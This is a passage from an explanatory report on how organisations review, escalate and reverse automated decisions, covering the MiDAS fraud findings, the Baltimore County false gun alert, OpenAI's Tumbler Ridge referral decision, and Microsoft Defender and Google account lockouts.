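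Analysts now also consult language models while they investigate. *LLMs in the SOC* (Singh, Tariq and colleagues, 2025) examined 3,090 questions that 45 analysts at one security company put to a model over ten months. Most asked for an explanation of a command or log entry, or for help with wording. Only about 4% asked for a verdict, such as whether something was malicious. The analysts evidently kept the formal decision for themselves, but we can't tell from the questions how much the model's answers influenced them. An analyst who is told that a command "is commonly used to steal passwords" may not need to ask whether it is malicious.

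Such tools may also help reviewers. In 2025 the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, tested 148 analysts on two investigations, one of which concerned failed sign-ins to Entra. Those with an AI assistant finished 45% to 61% faster and were 22% to 29% more accurate. Dropzone AI, which makes the assistant, was the study's partner. The study measured the benefit of a tool that works well. Unlike the Pakistani trial with doctors, it didn't test how often people notice when a tool's output is confident but wrong, for example when it identifies the wrong person as responsible.

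### Michigan's fraud findings

The largest set of real cases comes from unemployment insurance rather than security. In October 2013 the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency introduced MiDAS, a system that compared claimants' and employers' reports and looked for signs of fraud. It often spread a person's earnings evenly over a quarter, so someone who worked in January, lost the job and claimed benefits in March could appear to have worked and claimed at the same time.

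According to the claimants' allegations, as the federal appeals court described them in *Cahoo v. SAS Analytics* (2019), MiDAS then sent the claimant a questionnaire and allowed ten days for a reply. Many of these questionnaires went to online accounts that people had stopped using once their benefits ended. If no reply came, the system could find the person guilty of fraud without anyone at the agency looking at the case. The penalty was four times the amount of the supposed overpayment, on top of the repayment.

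The agency later reviewed the fraud findings it had made between 1 October 2013 and 7 August 2015:

| How the agency made the finding | Cases | Share later found wrong |
|---|---|---|
| By software alone | 40,195 | 85% |
| With some staff involvement | 22,589 | 44% |

An earlier, partial review of 22,427 automated findings had put the error rate at 93%, which is why both figures circulate.

The agency wrongly accused people in roughly 34,000 of the automated cases and 10,000 of those with some staff involvement. The error rate was about half as high in the cases involving staff, which is compatible with a useful human check but can't establish how much the check achieved. The agency didn't assign cases to staff at random, so those that reached an employee may have been different from the start, for example because the claimant had replied to the questionnaire. "Some staff involvement" may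 also mean anything from a full investigation to a single step in the process.

They do show that the check was inadequate. The accusations were wrong 44% of the time, which is not much better than a coin toss, and the agency imposed severe penalties based on them. Employees who started from the same averaged earnings as the software would have had little reason to doubt its result. The case most closely resembles a security team whose analysts receive only the alert and the logs that produced it.

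### Can a human check make matters worse?

*The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2022) examines 41 policies from around the world. Some prohibit solely automated decisions, some require that officials keep their discretion, and others require meaningful human input. Green argues that they all assume people can oversee algorithms effectively, and that the research on human judgement mostly contradicts this.

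If this is right, the policies fail to protect people and may also do harm. An agency that would have struggled to justify a faulty system can now point to the official who reviews its output. The public feels safer than it should. When something goes wrong, the blame tends to fall on that official, who had forty seconds per case, rather than on the managers who bought the system and set the workload. The first Uber judgment fits this argument quite well, since a description of two reviewers was enough to end the legal inquiry into what the software had done.

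Green proposes reversing the burden of proof rather than removing the reviewers. Before an agency uses an algorithm, it should justify the use and provide evidence that people can oversee that system in the way the agency intends. The public should then be able to examine and reject the justification. Under this proposal, before turning on automatic disablement, a university would test whether its analysts can spot a wrongful lockout.

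One reply is that people do more than correct errors. Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023), in *Humans in the Loop*, list other roles, such as treating the person affected with dignity or being someone who can be held responsible. *Better together* also connects human oversight to accountability and empathy, as well as to preventing bias. A locked-out student may well value a conversation with someone who understands what an exam means. These roles are a good reason to keep people involved, but they answer only part of Green's objection. Empathy doesn't give the student access to the exam, and an organisation that wants its reviewers to provide empathy shouldn't advertise them as a check on accuracy.

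Another reply accepts Green's evidence but disputes how widely it applies. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Baum and colleagues, 2024) argues that oversight can work if the overseer has the power to intervene, understands the situation well enough, controls their own actions and has the right intentions. In many of the failures described above, at least one of these conditions was plainly missing. The MiDAS questionnaires, for example, left staff without the claimants' side of the story. On this view, poor results show that organisations have set up review badly, but don't show how well people could do under better conditions.

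Green and Sterz and colleagues are closer in practice than they look. Green asks for evidence that oversight works in a given setting, and Sterz and colleagues describe the conditions it needs to work. Neither would accept a reviewer's name on a form as sufficient. They disagree mostly about what to expect from an untested review, and on that point the evidence favours Green.

### What might make a review better

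**Judging before seeing the recommendation** has some experimental support. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested 199 people on choices about nutrition. Some designs made people decide before they saw the AI's suggestion, wait for it, or ask for it. As a group, these designs made people less likely to accept wrong suggestions than designs that only added an explanation. Participants liked the most effective designs least, which may discourage an organisation from keeping them.

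However, reviewers can also be too ready to disagree with the machine. In *Who Goes First?* (Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues, 2022), 19 veterinary radiologists read X-rays with AI assistance. Those who recorded their own view first were less likely to agree with the AI afterwards, whether it was right or wrong, and less likely to ask for a colleague's opinion when they disagreed with it. This supports Ghanem's caution in treating the benefit of judging first as a hypothesis. In a security team, the same effect could lead reviewers to clear more innocent people but also to restore more accounts to attackers.

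**Seeded test cases** are examples with a known answer that someone secretly mixes into the reviewer's work. Airports do this by projecting fictional weapons into X-ray images of luggage. The method addresses people's tendency to overlook things they rarely encounter. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) asked volunteers to find tools in cluttered images. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half of the images contained one, but 30% when only one image in a hundred did.

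An analyst who reviews the actions of a 99% precise detector is in a similar position, because only one case in a hundred is a mistake. A security team could test its analysts by adding invented records of wrongful lockouts to their queue, without locking anyone out. If the analysts release 30 of 50 such accounts, they catch about 60% of mistakes. With 2,000 real lockouts a year, 20 of them wrong, the team could expect to miss about eight. This estimate would be far more informative than a policy document if the invented cases were as difficult as the real ones. In a follow-up study in 2007, Wolfe and colleagues also found that short bursts of frequent targets, with feedback, improved detection when targets became rare again. Both studies used images, and it is not yet known whether the same effect occurs with sign-in records.

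**More time per case** made participants less attached to the AI's wrong answers in an experiment reported in *Deciding Fast and Slow* (Rastogi, Zhang and colleagues, 2022). Allowing the extra time where the AI was least confident worked well, and a security team could do the same with borderline lockouts. Measuring review times can also expose reviews that can't have been genuine. ProPublica reported in 2023 that doctors at the American health insurer Cigna had spent an average of 1.2 seconds on each of more than 300,000 refused claims over two months. Cigna disputed the report's account of its process. Review times are less useful for confirming that a review was good, because a long review isn't necessarily a careful one.

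**Hearing the person affected** has the strongest legal support but the weakest experimental support. It decided the outcome for driver 3, and under the European guidelines, reviewers should consider what the person adds. It also provides facts missing from the logs, such as the sales manager's train journey. But reviewers in the experiments described above could not call the applicant or account holder, so the experiments didn't measure how many mistakes a call would prevent.

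The Michigan case shows that it matters how people are invited to respond. The agency invited claimants to respond, but in a place where many of them never looked. A message to a disabled mailbox would be no better. As with a countdown warning, the team should contact the person on a phone number registered before the incident, in case an attacker controls the account.

The override rate is easy to measure but also easy to misread. Suppose the software disables 1,000 accounts a year and analysts reverse ten of those actions. Perfect reviewers would produce that result if the detector were 99% precise, but so would analysts who released the ten people who complained most persistently, including some whose accounts an attacker still controlled. A rate of zero over a whole year is suspicious, but no particular rate proves that the reviews are good. The team has to compare overrides with the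 results of seeded cases and with what later turned out to be true.

Staff also need to feel free to override. An analyst may have to explain to the head of security why they released an account that proves to be hijacked, but may never hear about an innocent person they left locked out. The British regulator, as summarised in Data Protection Report's *ICO blog post on AI and solely automated decision-making* (2019), advises teaching reviewers a healthy scepticism, telling them how often the system could be wrong and assuring them that overriding it won't count against them. Parasuraman and Manzey's review suggests that the teaching alone will achieve little. Changing what happens to the analyst afterwards might achieve more, for instance by requiring the same short explanation for confirming a lockout as for reversing it. Beck and colleagues' result makes this plausible, although their participants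 labelled images and had no superior to answer to.

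## When should a case go from the security team to HR, lawyers, an academic board or the police?

A security analyst can usually find out whether an intruder was using an account, but not whether an employee had permission to copy a file or whether a student broke an exam rule. Other people have to answer those questions, so the analyst needs to know when to hand the case over. Doing so too early can turn a false alarm into a disciplinary matter, while waiting too long may mean that evidence disappears or a real danger goes unreported.

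### What to settle before the first alert

An escalation path is a set of rules for handing a case over. The organisation needs to decide six things in advance, because nobody will have time to negotiate them at 3 a.m.:

1. which finding triggers a referral;
2. who receives it;
3. how soon that person has to respond;
4. which evidence goes with it;
5. who decides if nobody answers;
6. how a cancellation reaches everyone who received the alert.

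The trigger should be something the team has found out, not the severity label on the alert. A rule that sent every "high severity" alert to HR would have sent the sales manager's USB stick there too. A better trigger is that the team has found no sign of an intruder and still can't explain what the employee did. Each recipient needs a different trigger:

| Recipient | Good reason to refer | Poor reason to refer |
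|---|---|---|
| HR | The employee seems to have acted deliberately, and the logs can't show whether they had permission | The alert contains the employee's name |
| Lawyers | A legal deadline, a likely dispute or a request from the police | None needed for a general question that leaves out the name |
| Academic board | Evidence that the student personally broke an academic rule | The student's account or laptop was involved in an attack |
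| Police | Danger to someone's safety, or a crime that the organisation has decided to report | The software rated the case as urgent |

When nobody answers an escalation, the next step should depend on which mistake would be worse. If the HR contact and their deputy both fail to reply, the security team can keep a file locked for a few more hours, but it shouldn't treat their silence as permission to accuse the employee. If someone's life may be in danger, whoever sees the threat should call the emergency services and tell a manager afterwards.

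By the time an analyst withdraws an alert, other people may have forwarded it, copied it into a ticket or taken a screenshot, and closing the original doesn't change those copies. The analyst therefore needs a list of everyone who received the alert, and confirmation from anyone who could still act on it that they know it was withdrawn.

### What the official guidance recommends

In their guidance for NIST, Nelson and colleagues recommend procedures that set out what staff must report, to whom and when. They also want the incident response policy to state which roles may disconnect or confiscate equipment. They leave it to each organisation to decide what happens if nobody answers.

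The guidance on HR contains two thresholds. In the description of roles, HR may become involved if the organisation suspects an employee of causing an incident on purpose. In the later recommendations, the team should notify HR when malicious insider activity "has occurred". An organisation that followed only the later passage might keep HR out until the security team had concluded that the employee was malicious, which the team is badly placed to judge. It seems better to involve HR while the employee's intent is still uncertain. Both thresholds require intent, so a hijacked account or a careless click wouldn't meet either.

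Nelson and colleagues suggest that the security team consult lawyers when an incident could lead to a prosecution or a lawsuit, and before it lets an attacker carry on under observation to gather more evidence. For contact with the police, they recommend written criteria, management approval and designated people to make contact. An organisation that pays an outside company to watch its systems at night should define in the contract what that company may do on its behalf. Otherwise a contractor may have to guess whether to contact HR about an employee they have never met.

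The *Insider Threat Mitigation Guide* from CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, and Carnegie Mellon University's *Common Sense Guide to Mitigating Insider Threats* both recommend a standing group that includes HR and legal counsel, so that the security team doesn't judge colleagues alone. CISA's guide also treats insider threat work partly as a way to help people in difficulty before they do harm.

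This approach brings HR in earlier than NIST's does, which helps because HR knows who has resigned and the security team often doesn't. Researchers at Carnegie Mellon found that many employees who stole intellectual property did so within about a month of leaving. The drawback is that each time the security team asks about a named employee, one more person learns that the employee is under suspicion. A reasonable compromise is a single HR contact who answers factual questions, such as whether someone is about to leave, without opening a case.

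The insider-threat guides and NIST both advise that few people should know who the suspect is. Nelson and colleagues write that incident records can identify users "who may have performed inappropriate actions", and say only authorised staff should have access to them. Some insider-risk tools go further and show analysts a pseudonym instead of the name. This works while an analyst is sorting alerts, but the analyst needs the name to phone someone whose account the software has just disabled.

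### An account disabled at 02:10

Suppose security software disables the account of an engineer at a construction company at 02:10 on a Tuesday, after the account has downloaded 6,200 files in forty minutes.

The analyst on call opens the case at 02:25 and first reviews the containment. The download has stopped, and no other account shows the same pattern. According to the staff rota, the engineer starts work on a building site at 07:00 and will need the site plans. Leaving her account disabled overnight does her little harm, so he keeps it disabled and gives himself until 06:30 to decide what to do next.

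At 02:40 he looks for an innocent explanation. The sign-in came from the engineer's usual home address, on a laptop the company gave her on Monday. A new laptop copies its owner's project folders when it first connects, which accounts for 5,900 of the files. The other 300 come from a folder of old bids that belongs to another team. He finds no sign that any of them have left the laptop.

An intruder could still be controlling the laptop, so at 06:15 the analyst rings the phone number that the engineer registered when she joined. He asks whether she has the new laptop and whether she started the download. She says she left it copying overnight and added the bids folder herself. He doesn't ask why she wanted the bids, because that question is about her conduct and she may be entitled to advice before she answers. If she offers a reason anyway, he writes it down in her own words. At 06:30 he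 restores her account but blocks the bids folder and any transfer of files outside the company.

The security manager takes over at 09:00. Without mentioning the engineer, she asks the team that owns the bids folder whether other staff may use it. If they said yes, the case would end there and wouldn't go to HR, but they reply that staff from other teams need permission from their own manager. To find out whether the engineer had permission, the security manager has to ask the engineer's manager, who will then know that somebody has doubts about the engineer.

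At this point, the security team should stop making decisions about the engineer. The security manager refers the case to the HR contact, copies in the company's lawyer, and asks for a response by noon. She sends the sign-in times, the list of 300 files, the explanation for the other 5,900 and the engineer's statement, and says the team has found no sign that files left the laptop. She either leaves out the software's label, "possible exfiltration", or explains that it describes a pattern of activity and isn't a finding.

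HR then decides whether to speak to the engineer's manager and whether to begin a workplace procedure. The security team still decides whether the account is safe to use, and it answers HR's technical questions. At 11:30 the engineer's manager confirms that he had asked her to check some quantities in old bids. HR tells the security manager, who withdraws the alert and informs the analyst and the lawyer. The folder's owners never learned the engineer's name, so the security manager tells them only that the matter is closed.

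If the sign-in had come from an unknown device abroad, the engineer would probably be a victim, and HR would only need to know that she couldn't work. The lawyer would need to know much sooner, because under the GDPR an organisation generally has 72 hours to notify the regulator after it becomes aware of a personal data breach, unless the breach is unlikely to put people at risk. If the analyst had confirmed at 02:40 on Tuesday that an intruder had taken personal data, the company would have until 02:40 on Friday.

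### A cancelled alert in Baltimore County

Two real cases show how badly referrals can go wrong. In both, software raised an alert about a person, people reviewed it, and someone had to decide whether to involve the police. Neither alert came from cybersecurity software.

On the evening of 20 October 2025, an AI system flagged a student outside Kenwood High School in Baltimore County, Maryland, as possibly holding a gun. He had been eating Doritos after football practice. The system, made by Omnilert, searches images from the schools' existing security cameras for firearms.

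Baltimore County Public Schools' *October 28, 2025 Staff and Community Update* (2025) describes a protocol in which trained staff in the central safety department review each alert and either validate or cancel it. They notify the police only if they validate it. Other staff, including school administrators, also receive the alerts and cancellations, but only "for awareness purposes".

The school system's timeline runs as follows:

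- 7:04 p.m.: Omnilert's system issues the alert.
- 7:05 to 7:06 p.m.: Two school safety officials and a facilitator from the county police review the alert and cancel it.
- 7:17 p.m.: The principal reports the alert to the school's police officer, who calls the local precinct because it is after school hours.
- 7:23 p.m.: The first officer arrives in response to a report of a suspicious person with a weapon.

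According to The Baltimore Banner, the principal opened the alert in a text message, followed a link to the video and enlarged the image. Maryland's Inspector General for Education found that someone zooming in this way on a phone could overlook the text announcing the cancellation. Officers had already drawn their guns on the student by the time the principal noticed the cancellation, which happened only after the principal tried to reach the safety staff and learned from the police that they had already cleared the grounds.

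The human review was quick and correct, but it didn't control what happened next. Fifteen people had received the alert, five from the school system and ten from the police, and at least one person who was sent it only for information could still set off a police response. The cancellation was a separate message that didn't change the alert the principal was looking at.

The report also seems to have become more definite as people passed it on. The software had detected an object that looked like a gun. Bureau of AI's *Canceled AI Gun Alert Still Brought Armed Police*, a secondary account of the inspector general's findings, reports that the principal's text described the object as "maybe not" a gun. The officers who arrived were looking for a person with a weapon. A referral should therefore include the sender's doubts and the name of whoever last reviewed the alert, so that the recipient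 can check with that person.

The inspector general recommended that the school system review how many people get the alerts, use Omnilert's app in place of text messages, and train senior staff and police twice a year. According to WMAR's *State officials say AI system didn't discriminate based on color*, investigators also warned that the school system loses control of alert notifications once the police are involved. The school system accepted the recommendations and said it had retrained all administrators in November 2025. Its earlier training is harder to assess because it had no attendance logs to show investigators.

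Training helps only if people remember it when they are frightened. Marking the original image as cancelled wherever someone opens it would be more dependable. Police dispatchers could also call the safety department while officers are on their way. This wouldn't delay the response to a real gun, and if dispatchers had called at 7:18, the officers could have learned of the cancellation before they arrived.

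The inspector general found no racial bias in the software. The student is Black, and his grandfather still believes that bias played a part. The grandfather also asked whether the principal would have called the police about white students, according to The Baltimore Banner. The finding about the software doesn't resolve that question, because the principal made the decision after the software's role had ended.

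On 17 November 2026, four current and former students sued Omnilert, the county, the school board, and individual school officials and police officers (Ofonagoro, 2026, *Students Sue Omnilert Over False AI Gun Alert*). No court has yet tested their allegations. According to Bot Mutiny's *Omnilert Sued Over AI Gun Alert on Doritos Bag* (2026), which summarises the Guardian's coverage, the students allege that at least six police cars came and that officers handcuffed and searched them. They also allege that Omnilert's own reviewers looked at the image and forwarded it without noticing the mistake, and that the principal sent a screenshot of the footage to the school's police officer more than ten minutes after the alert was cancelled.

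Griffith (2026), in *Students sue Baltimore County schools*, quotes the students' claim that officials used the technology "with no standards or protocols to protect against false Alerts". But the school system described a protocol a week after the incident, so the dispute may be about whether a protocol that one recipient could bypass by accident offered any real protection. The students want the court to stop the county from using such systems until it has adequate procedures for verifying and cancelling alerts.

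### A ban without a referral at OpenAI

On 10 February 2026 an 18-year-old in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, killed her mother and stepbrother at home. She then killed five children and a teacher at a local secondary school before taking her own life, according to DW. Eight months earlier, OpenAI had banned her ChatGPT account without telling the police.

In a letter to Canada's AI minister, O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice president of global policy, described how the company handled the Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT account. An automated system detected the account in June 2025. People then reviewed it to decide whether the user had broken the company's rules and whether to refer her to the police. They banned the account, but did not find the "credible and imminent planning" that a referral then required. The Canadian police confirmed that OpenAI contacted them after the attack (Vancouver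 Sun, *RCMP confirm police were contacted about Tumbler Ridge shooter’s ChatGPT*, 2026).

The Next Web's *OpenAI knew. It chose not to call the police* (2026) reports that about a dozen employees reviewed the account and some recommended telling the police, but the company's leadership overruled them. O'Leary's letter mentions the human review but not a disagreement.

The ban stopped her from using one account, but it couldn't reduce any danger she posed to other people. It also meant that OpenAI could no longer see what she might have gone on to write there. OpenAI discovered that she had used a second account only after her name became public.

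The threshold was also hard to meet because a reviewer can see only what someone types, and a person planning an attack may never mention a date or a target. O'Leary writes that OpenAI has since made its criteria more flexible for this reason, so a user no longer has to discuss the target, means and timing of an attack before the company can refer them. Experts in mental health and behaviour now help with difficult cases. OpenAI says that it would refer the account it banned in June 2025 under the new criteria. It also promised direct contacts with the Canadian police, better detection of banned users who return, and periodic reviews of the thresholds in its automated systems.

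OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, later apologised for not alerting the police. British Columbia's premier, David Eby, called the apology "necessary, and yet grossly insufficient". A referral in June would have given the police eight months to act, but nobody can know what they would have found or whether they could have prevented the attack.

In Baltimore County, a school principal could call the police after the reviewers had decided against it. OpenAI's leaders could apparently overrule some reviewers who wanted to call the police. A rule for handling disagreements would have helped in both places. The county could have required the principal to speak to the safety department before calling the police about an alert alone. OpenAI could have automatically sent a reviewer's recommendation to contact the police to an outside expert if a manager rejected it.

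### Too many referrals or too few

Edelson's *Before Tumbler Ridge, Reporting Suggests OpenAI Made a Choice* reports that OpenAI was cautious because it worried that frequent referrals to the police could distress young people if officers turned up unannounced. Edelson is a law firm campaigning on the case and is very critical of OpenAI, but the concern is reasonable.

Frequent referrals can lead to students being hospitalised against their will. Fortune (2025) reports that the school district's safety programme in Polk County, Florida, received nearly 500 alerts in four years from Gaggle, a service that monitors what students write. These led to 72 involuntary hospitalisations under a state law on mental health emergencies, or about one for every seven alerts. Some may have saved a child's life and others may have traumatised a child who was in no danger, but we can't tell from the totals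 how many did either.

Loosening the threshold for police referrals catches more future attackers but also reports more people who would never attack anyone. Suppose a platform's reviewers see 10,000 worrying accounts a year, and ten of them belong to people who will attack someone. Under a strict rule, the reviewers refer 100 accounts, including three of the future attackers. Under a looser rule, they refer 2,000, including eight. The looser rule adds five future attackers and 1,895 people who would never have attacked anyone, or 379 such people for each additional attacker.

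Whether this is worthwhile depends heavily on what the police do with a referral. Many people would probably accept 379 unnecessary phone calls or quiet visits from a trained officer for a chance to prevent a school shooting, but far fewer would accept 379 armed responses like the one at Kenwood. The direct contacts that OpenAI promised could therefore matter as much as its new criteria, if the officer who receives the referral assesses the case before sending anyone.

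An escalation process that works as designed will still sometimes send police to a false alarm. A few weeks after the Kenwood incident, another Omnilert alert brought officers to Parkville High School. WMAR's *AI gun detection system prompts false alarm at Baltimore County high school* reports that students had to move to another area during the search and officers found no weapon. A reviewer who can't rule out a gun because the image is blurred may be right to call the police.

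Most security cases involve no physical danger, so delaying a referral usually does less harm. Once the software has blocked the bids folder, the construction company loses little by waiting until the morning to ask HR about the engineer. A referral at 02:15 would have given HR a name and an alarming label seven hours before anyone could explain the label. Organisations can therefore set a high threshold for sending a case to HR or an academic board, as long as the containment holds and the team preserves the evidence. They need a lower threshold for threats to life, because waiting for certainty can do far more harm than an unnecessary phone call.

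## Who can reverse the action, and what cannot be undone?

The analyst at the construction company could restore the engineer's account at 06:30 because his login let him re-enable accounts, his employer had left that decision to him, and he was on duty. An override needs someone who has the technical access and the authority, and who can be reached in time. Organisations often divide these among different people. At a university, the exams office may know that a student needs an account back within ten minutes but have no access to the security software, while a night contractor has the access but no permission to restore anyone's account.

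### Ibrahim Diallo's three weeks

In 2018 Ibrahim Diallo, a software developer in Los Angeles, published an account of how an automated process ended his job and his managers couldn't stop it. The process cut off his access much as a security action would, although it wasn't strictly one because nobody suspected him of an attack.

According to a BBC report in the AI Incident Database, a contract worker's entry pass stopped working, and his manager promised to order a new one. He was then logged out of his work system, and a colleague saw the word "Inactive" next to his name. His recruiter had received an email saying that his contract was over. The next day he could use only his Linux machine, and after lunch two people came to escort him from the building because they had received an email instructing them to.

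Diallo was eight months into a three-year contract. He told the Australian broadcaster ABC, in a report also held in the AI Incident Database, that the company had just changed owners and was moving to a new system. The company had laid off his previous manager, who never renewed the contract's end date in the new system. When that date arrived, the system began the termination without human approval and sent people hundreds of emails with instructions to disable parts of his access. Getting him back to work took three weeks, for which the company didn't pay him.

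Tesio's *The Machine Fired Me* quotes Diallo describing a furious director who demanded to know who was sending the emails. Over the three weeks the case went to "bigger and more powerful titles", but nobody could do anything about it. Escalating the case added authority, which the director presumably already had, but it didn't give the managers a way to stop the process.

Re-enabling one login wouldn't have been enough either, because other people still had orders to disable the rest. An override has to correct the record or rule that triggered the action and cancel any orders already sent. The same applies to security lockouts. Some of the staff-account scripts that Microsoft warns about block users. If the staff database is wrong, an analyst could release an account in the morning and such a script might disable it again overnight.

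Slashdot reports that Diallo concluded people need a way to take over when a machine makes a mistake. According to an article in The Conversation, the problem was instead a lack of AI, because these simple systems had no understanding of the situation. More capable software might well have detected that Diallo's manager still expected him at work. But it would make other mistakes, so the company would still need someone who could stop it.

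### Releasing a device or an account

To restore access in Microsoft Defender, an analyst opens the incident, selects the device or account, and chooses "release from containment" or "enable user". Microsoft advises finishing the investigation first, because an early release could let an attacker resume the attack.

Defender's Action center lists past actions but doesn't show whether they remain in force. A newer column, still in preview, marks each action as active or inactive. After a large incident, an analyst who relied on the older list could easily overlook someone who is still locked out.

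As a further safeguard, the device isolation at QNET had a built-in automatic release, which Microsoft says is meant to prevent prolonged disruption to the business. Microsoft's description of disabled accounts includes no such release, so an organisation should assume that an account will stay disabled until somebody re-enables it.

Microsoft says that a customer's security team can undo all of attack disruption's automatic actions, but that nobody can undo what an analyst does through Live Response, Defender's remote command session on a device. A file that Defender quarantined from a network folder may also be unrecoverable if the system no longer has the credentials to reach it. One restore command brings back every custom-blocked file that Defender quarantined on the device in the past 30 days, so an analyst who uses it to recover one harmless file might also release a dangerous one.

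An organisation can also exempt accounts in advance. Microsoft's *Exclude assets from automated responses in automatic attack disruption* explains how a security administrator can exclude particular users, groups of devices or network addresses, though Microsoft recommends against it. For groups of devices, the administrator can instead let the software investigate but require approval before it acts. For user accounts, exclusion is the only option. A university that wanted to approve any lockout of a student during exams would therefore have to exclude the students altogether, have an analyst ready to disable a hijacked account by hand, and take the students off the list afterwards.

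### When the vendor caused the lockout

A local administrator can't correct the vendor's risk calculation, but can usually stop it from keeping people out. After the mistaken "leaked credentials" alerts in Entra, Rewterz reports, Microsoft told administrators to mark the affected users as safe. The administrator who wrote for Office 365 for IT Pros had already got back in by resetting his own password, although he suspected a false alarm. Microsoft documents several options, each of which requires particular permissions:

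| Step | Least powerful role that can take it | Drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Dismiss the user's risk | Security Operator | The old password still works, so a real intruder could return |
| Issue a temporary password | User Administrator | Someone has to get the password to the right person |
| Exclude the user from the blocking policy | Security or Conditional Access Administrator, depending on the policy | The user has less protection until someone ends the exclusion |
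| Turn the policy off | The same | Everyone has less protection |

Some blocks come from Entra itself rather than the customer's own policy. It automatically refuses sign-ins it rates as very likely to be malicious. For these, Microsoft suggests adding the company's network address to a trusted list or using a more modern sign-in method. Neither would help a student in a hotel with an up-to-date laptop.

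When hundreds of people are locked out, the administrator has to balance speed against care. Suppose a faulty update locks 400 accounts, three of which do have an intruder. Reviewing each account for five minutes would take one administrator more than 33 hours. Microsoft offers a script that can dismiss the risk flags on every user in the directory, which would be much faster but would also clear the three compromised accounts. A better approach is to release in bulk only the accounts whose sole alert came from the faulty update, and to review the rest by hand, starting with people who have an exam or a shift that day.

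Administrators cannot reverse any of these actions if they are locked out too, so Microsoft recommends having at least two emergency access accounts with full control of the directory. These accounts are usually not assigned to any one person, and the organisation keeps their credentials, such as physical security keys, in fireproof safes in separate places. Staff sign in to them by a different method from the one used for ordinary administrator accounts, and the organisation exempts them from rules that could block a sign-in. Because such an account would be very valuable to a thief, every use should trigger an alert and a later review. Staff should test the accounts at least every 90 days.

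CSO Online's *Microsoft previews automatic device isolation in Defender for Endpoint* (2026) reports a SANS Institute warning that an attacker could, under certain conditions, exploit Defender's automatic response to disable all user accounts. This is a further reason to have emergency accounts. Exempting an emergency account from the sign-in rules doesn't add it to attack disruption's separate exclusion list, so an organisation worried about this attack should check both.

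### An appeal that works without the account

Emergency accounts let administrators back in, but a locked-out nurse or student still has to reach an administrator. They can't email from a disabled mailbox, and the help desk's website may require the same login. The organisation therefore needs a phone number or staffed desk that people can use without their account and find offline, for instance on the back of a student card.

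Attackers will also use this route. A joint FBI and CISA advisory (2023, updated July 2025) describes criminals who pose as employees and persuade help desks to reset passwords and to move the employee's second sign-in factor, such as codes sent to a phone, to a device the criminals control. A help desk eager to correct false alarms could therefore give an attacker the account that the software had just protected.

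The help desk can verify most callers by calling them back on a number registered before the incident. This doesn't work for a courier whose phone is broken, so the help desk also needs another method, such as checking identity documents in person or having a manager who knows the caller vouch for them. It should also treat unlocking an account and registering a new phone as separate requests, and check requests for a new phone more strictly, because an impostor usually needs to register one, while someone who still has their old phone only needs the account unlocked.

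The help desk can start helping a caller before it knows who they are. If a student rings at 09:10 to say that they can't open an exam, the desk can record the time and alert the exams office, which can contact the student using the details in its own records. This gives a genuine student proof that they reported the problem during the exam, even if checking their identity takes until noon, and an impostor would gain very little from it.

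### Pressure on the person who decides

The person who can release a locked account may face pressure both to restore it quickly and to keep it locked. A sales director might want a colleague back online before a client meeting, while the head of security might be wary because an earlier account turned out to be hijacked. The EU's platform work rules protect reviewers from dismissal for doing their job, but they don't cover most security analysts, who depend on their employer's policy for protection.

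The employer's policy should judge analysts by whether they made the required checks. Suppose an analyst releases 200 accounts a year, and even careful checks leave a 1% chance that an intruder still controls a given account. The analyst can expect to release two compromised accounts a year without having done anything wrong. If the employer punishes the analyst for each one, the safest course for the analyst is to leave people locked out.

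If a manager overrules the analyst, in either direction, the manager should enter the decision under their own name. This discourages casual pressure and protects the analyst if the decision turns out badly. The software's instructions can also put pressure on staff. The guards who removed Diallo were following a threatening email, even though the director standing there objected. They needed to know which to follow when a manager's instructions conflicted with an automated message.

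### The father whose account stayed closed

A reviewer who has the power to restore an account can still refuse to do so. In August 2022 the New York Times reported on two fathers, in San Francisco and Houston, who had photographed their young sons' genital infections for medical purposes. According to the digital rights group EFF, Google's software wrongly flagged the photos as child abuse images in February 2021, and Google's employees failed to correct the mistake. Google reported both men to the authorities without telling them.

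The San Francisco father, whom the newspaper called Mark, learned that Google had disabled his account two days after he took the photos. Google rejected his appeal. Gizmodo reports that he heard about the police investigation ten months later. By then he had lost his email, phone number, photos and files. Information Age adds that he could no longer confirm his identity to other online services, so he was also locked out of several that had never suspected him of anything.

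The police cleared both men. Mark sent Google the police document concluding that there was "no crime committed", but Google still refused to restore the account, even after the newspaper contacted the company. The police had investigated the same photos and found an innocent explanation. After such a finding, a platform should at least reopen the case and give it to a reviewer who didn't make the original decision. Google may still apply its own rules, and a platform can have good reasons to exclude someone who has committed no crime.

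Neither father got his account back, according to Pixel Envy's *From 2022, on Google's Account Locking Practices*, though one retrieved some of his data because Google had turned it over to the police. A mother in Colorado lost her account after her nine-year-old used an old phone to upload a video of himself dancing naked. Google restored it after four months, once the New York Times had raised the case. Michael Tsai's blog post *Google Changes Appeals Process for Suspected Child Abuse Images* (2023) quotes the newspaper's report that Google didn't tell her the account was working again. According to the same post, Google disabled more than 270,000 accounts under these rules in 2021. Even if only one in a thousand was a mistake, Google would have wrongly disabled at least 270 accounts that year.

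Google changed its appeals process in December 2022 to let users give more context, according to Cybertechmag's *Google changes its appeals process for accounts flagged as containing CSAM* (2022). Google now says that a person reviews every newly identified image before the company acts on it, and that it restores the account if an appeal succeeds. Users get at most two appeals in these cases and can add information in the second.

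The extra context could have helped Mark, who could have shown a doctor's request. The human review is less reassuring, because Google's employees had already looked at his photos and made the same mistake as the software. Google's *Your account is disabled* tells people to start an appeal by signing in to the disabled account, which they can do only if they still have their password and any second factor. It also says that people disabled for child abuse content may be unable to download their data. A company can't return images it believes to be illegal, but that doesn't explain why an innocent person should lose years of email and contacts. Google added the download restriction to its published policy in August 2021, six months after disabling Mark's account.

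### A missed appeal in Florida

Whoever made the mistake cannot always undo the harm. In *Emerald Coast Utilities Authority v. Bear Marcus Pointe, LLC* (2017), the Florida District Court of Appeal considered the case of a law firm whose own spam filter probably kept it from receiving a court order.

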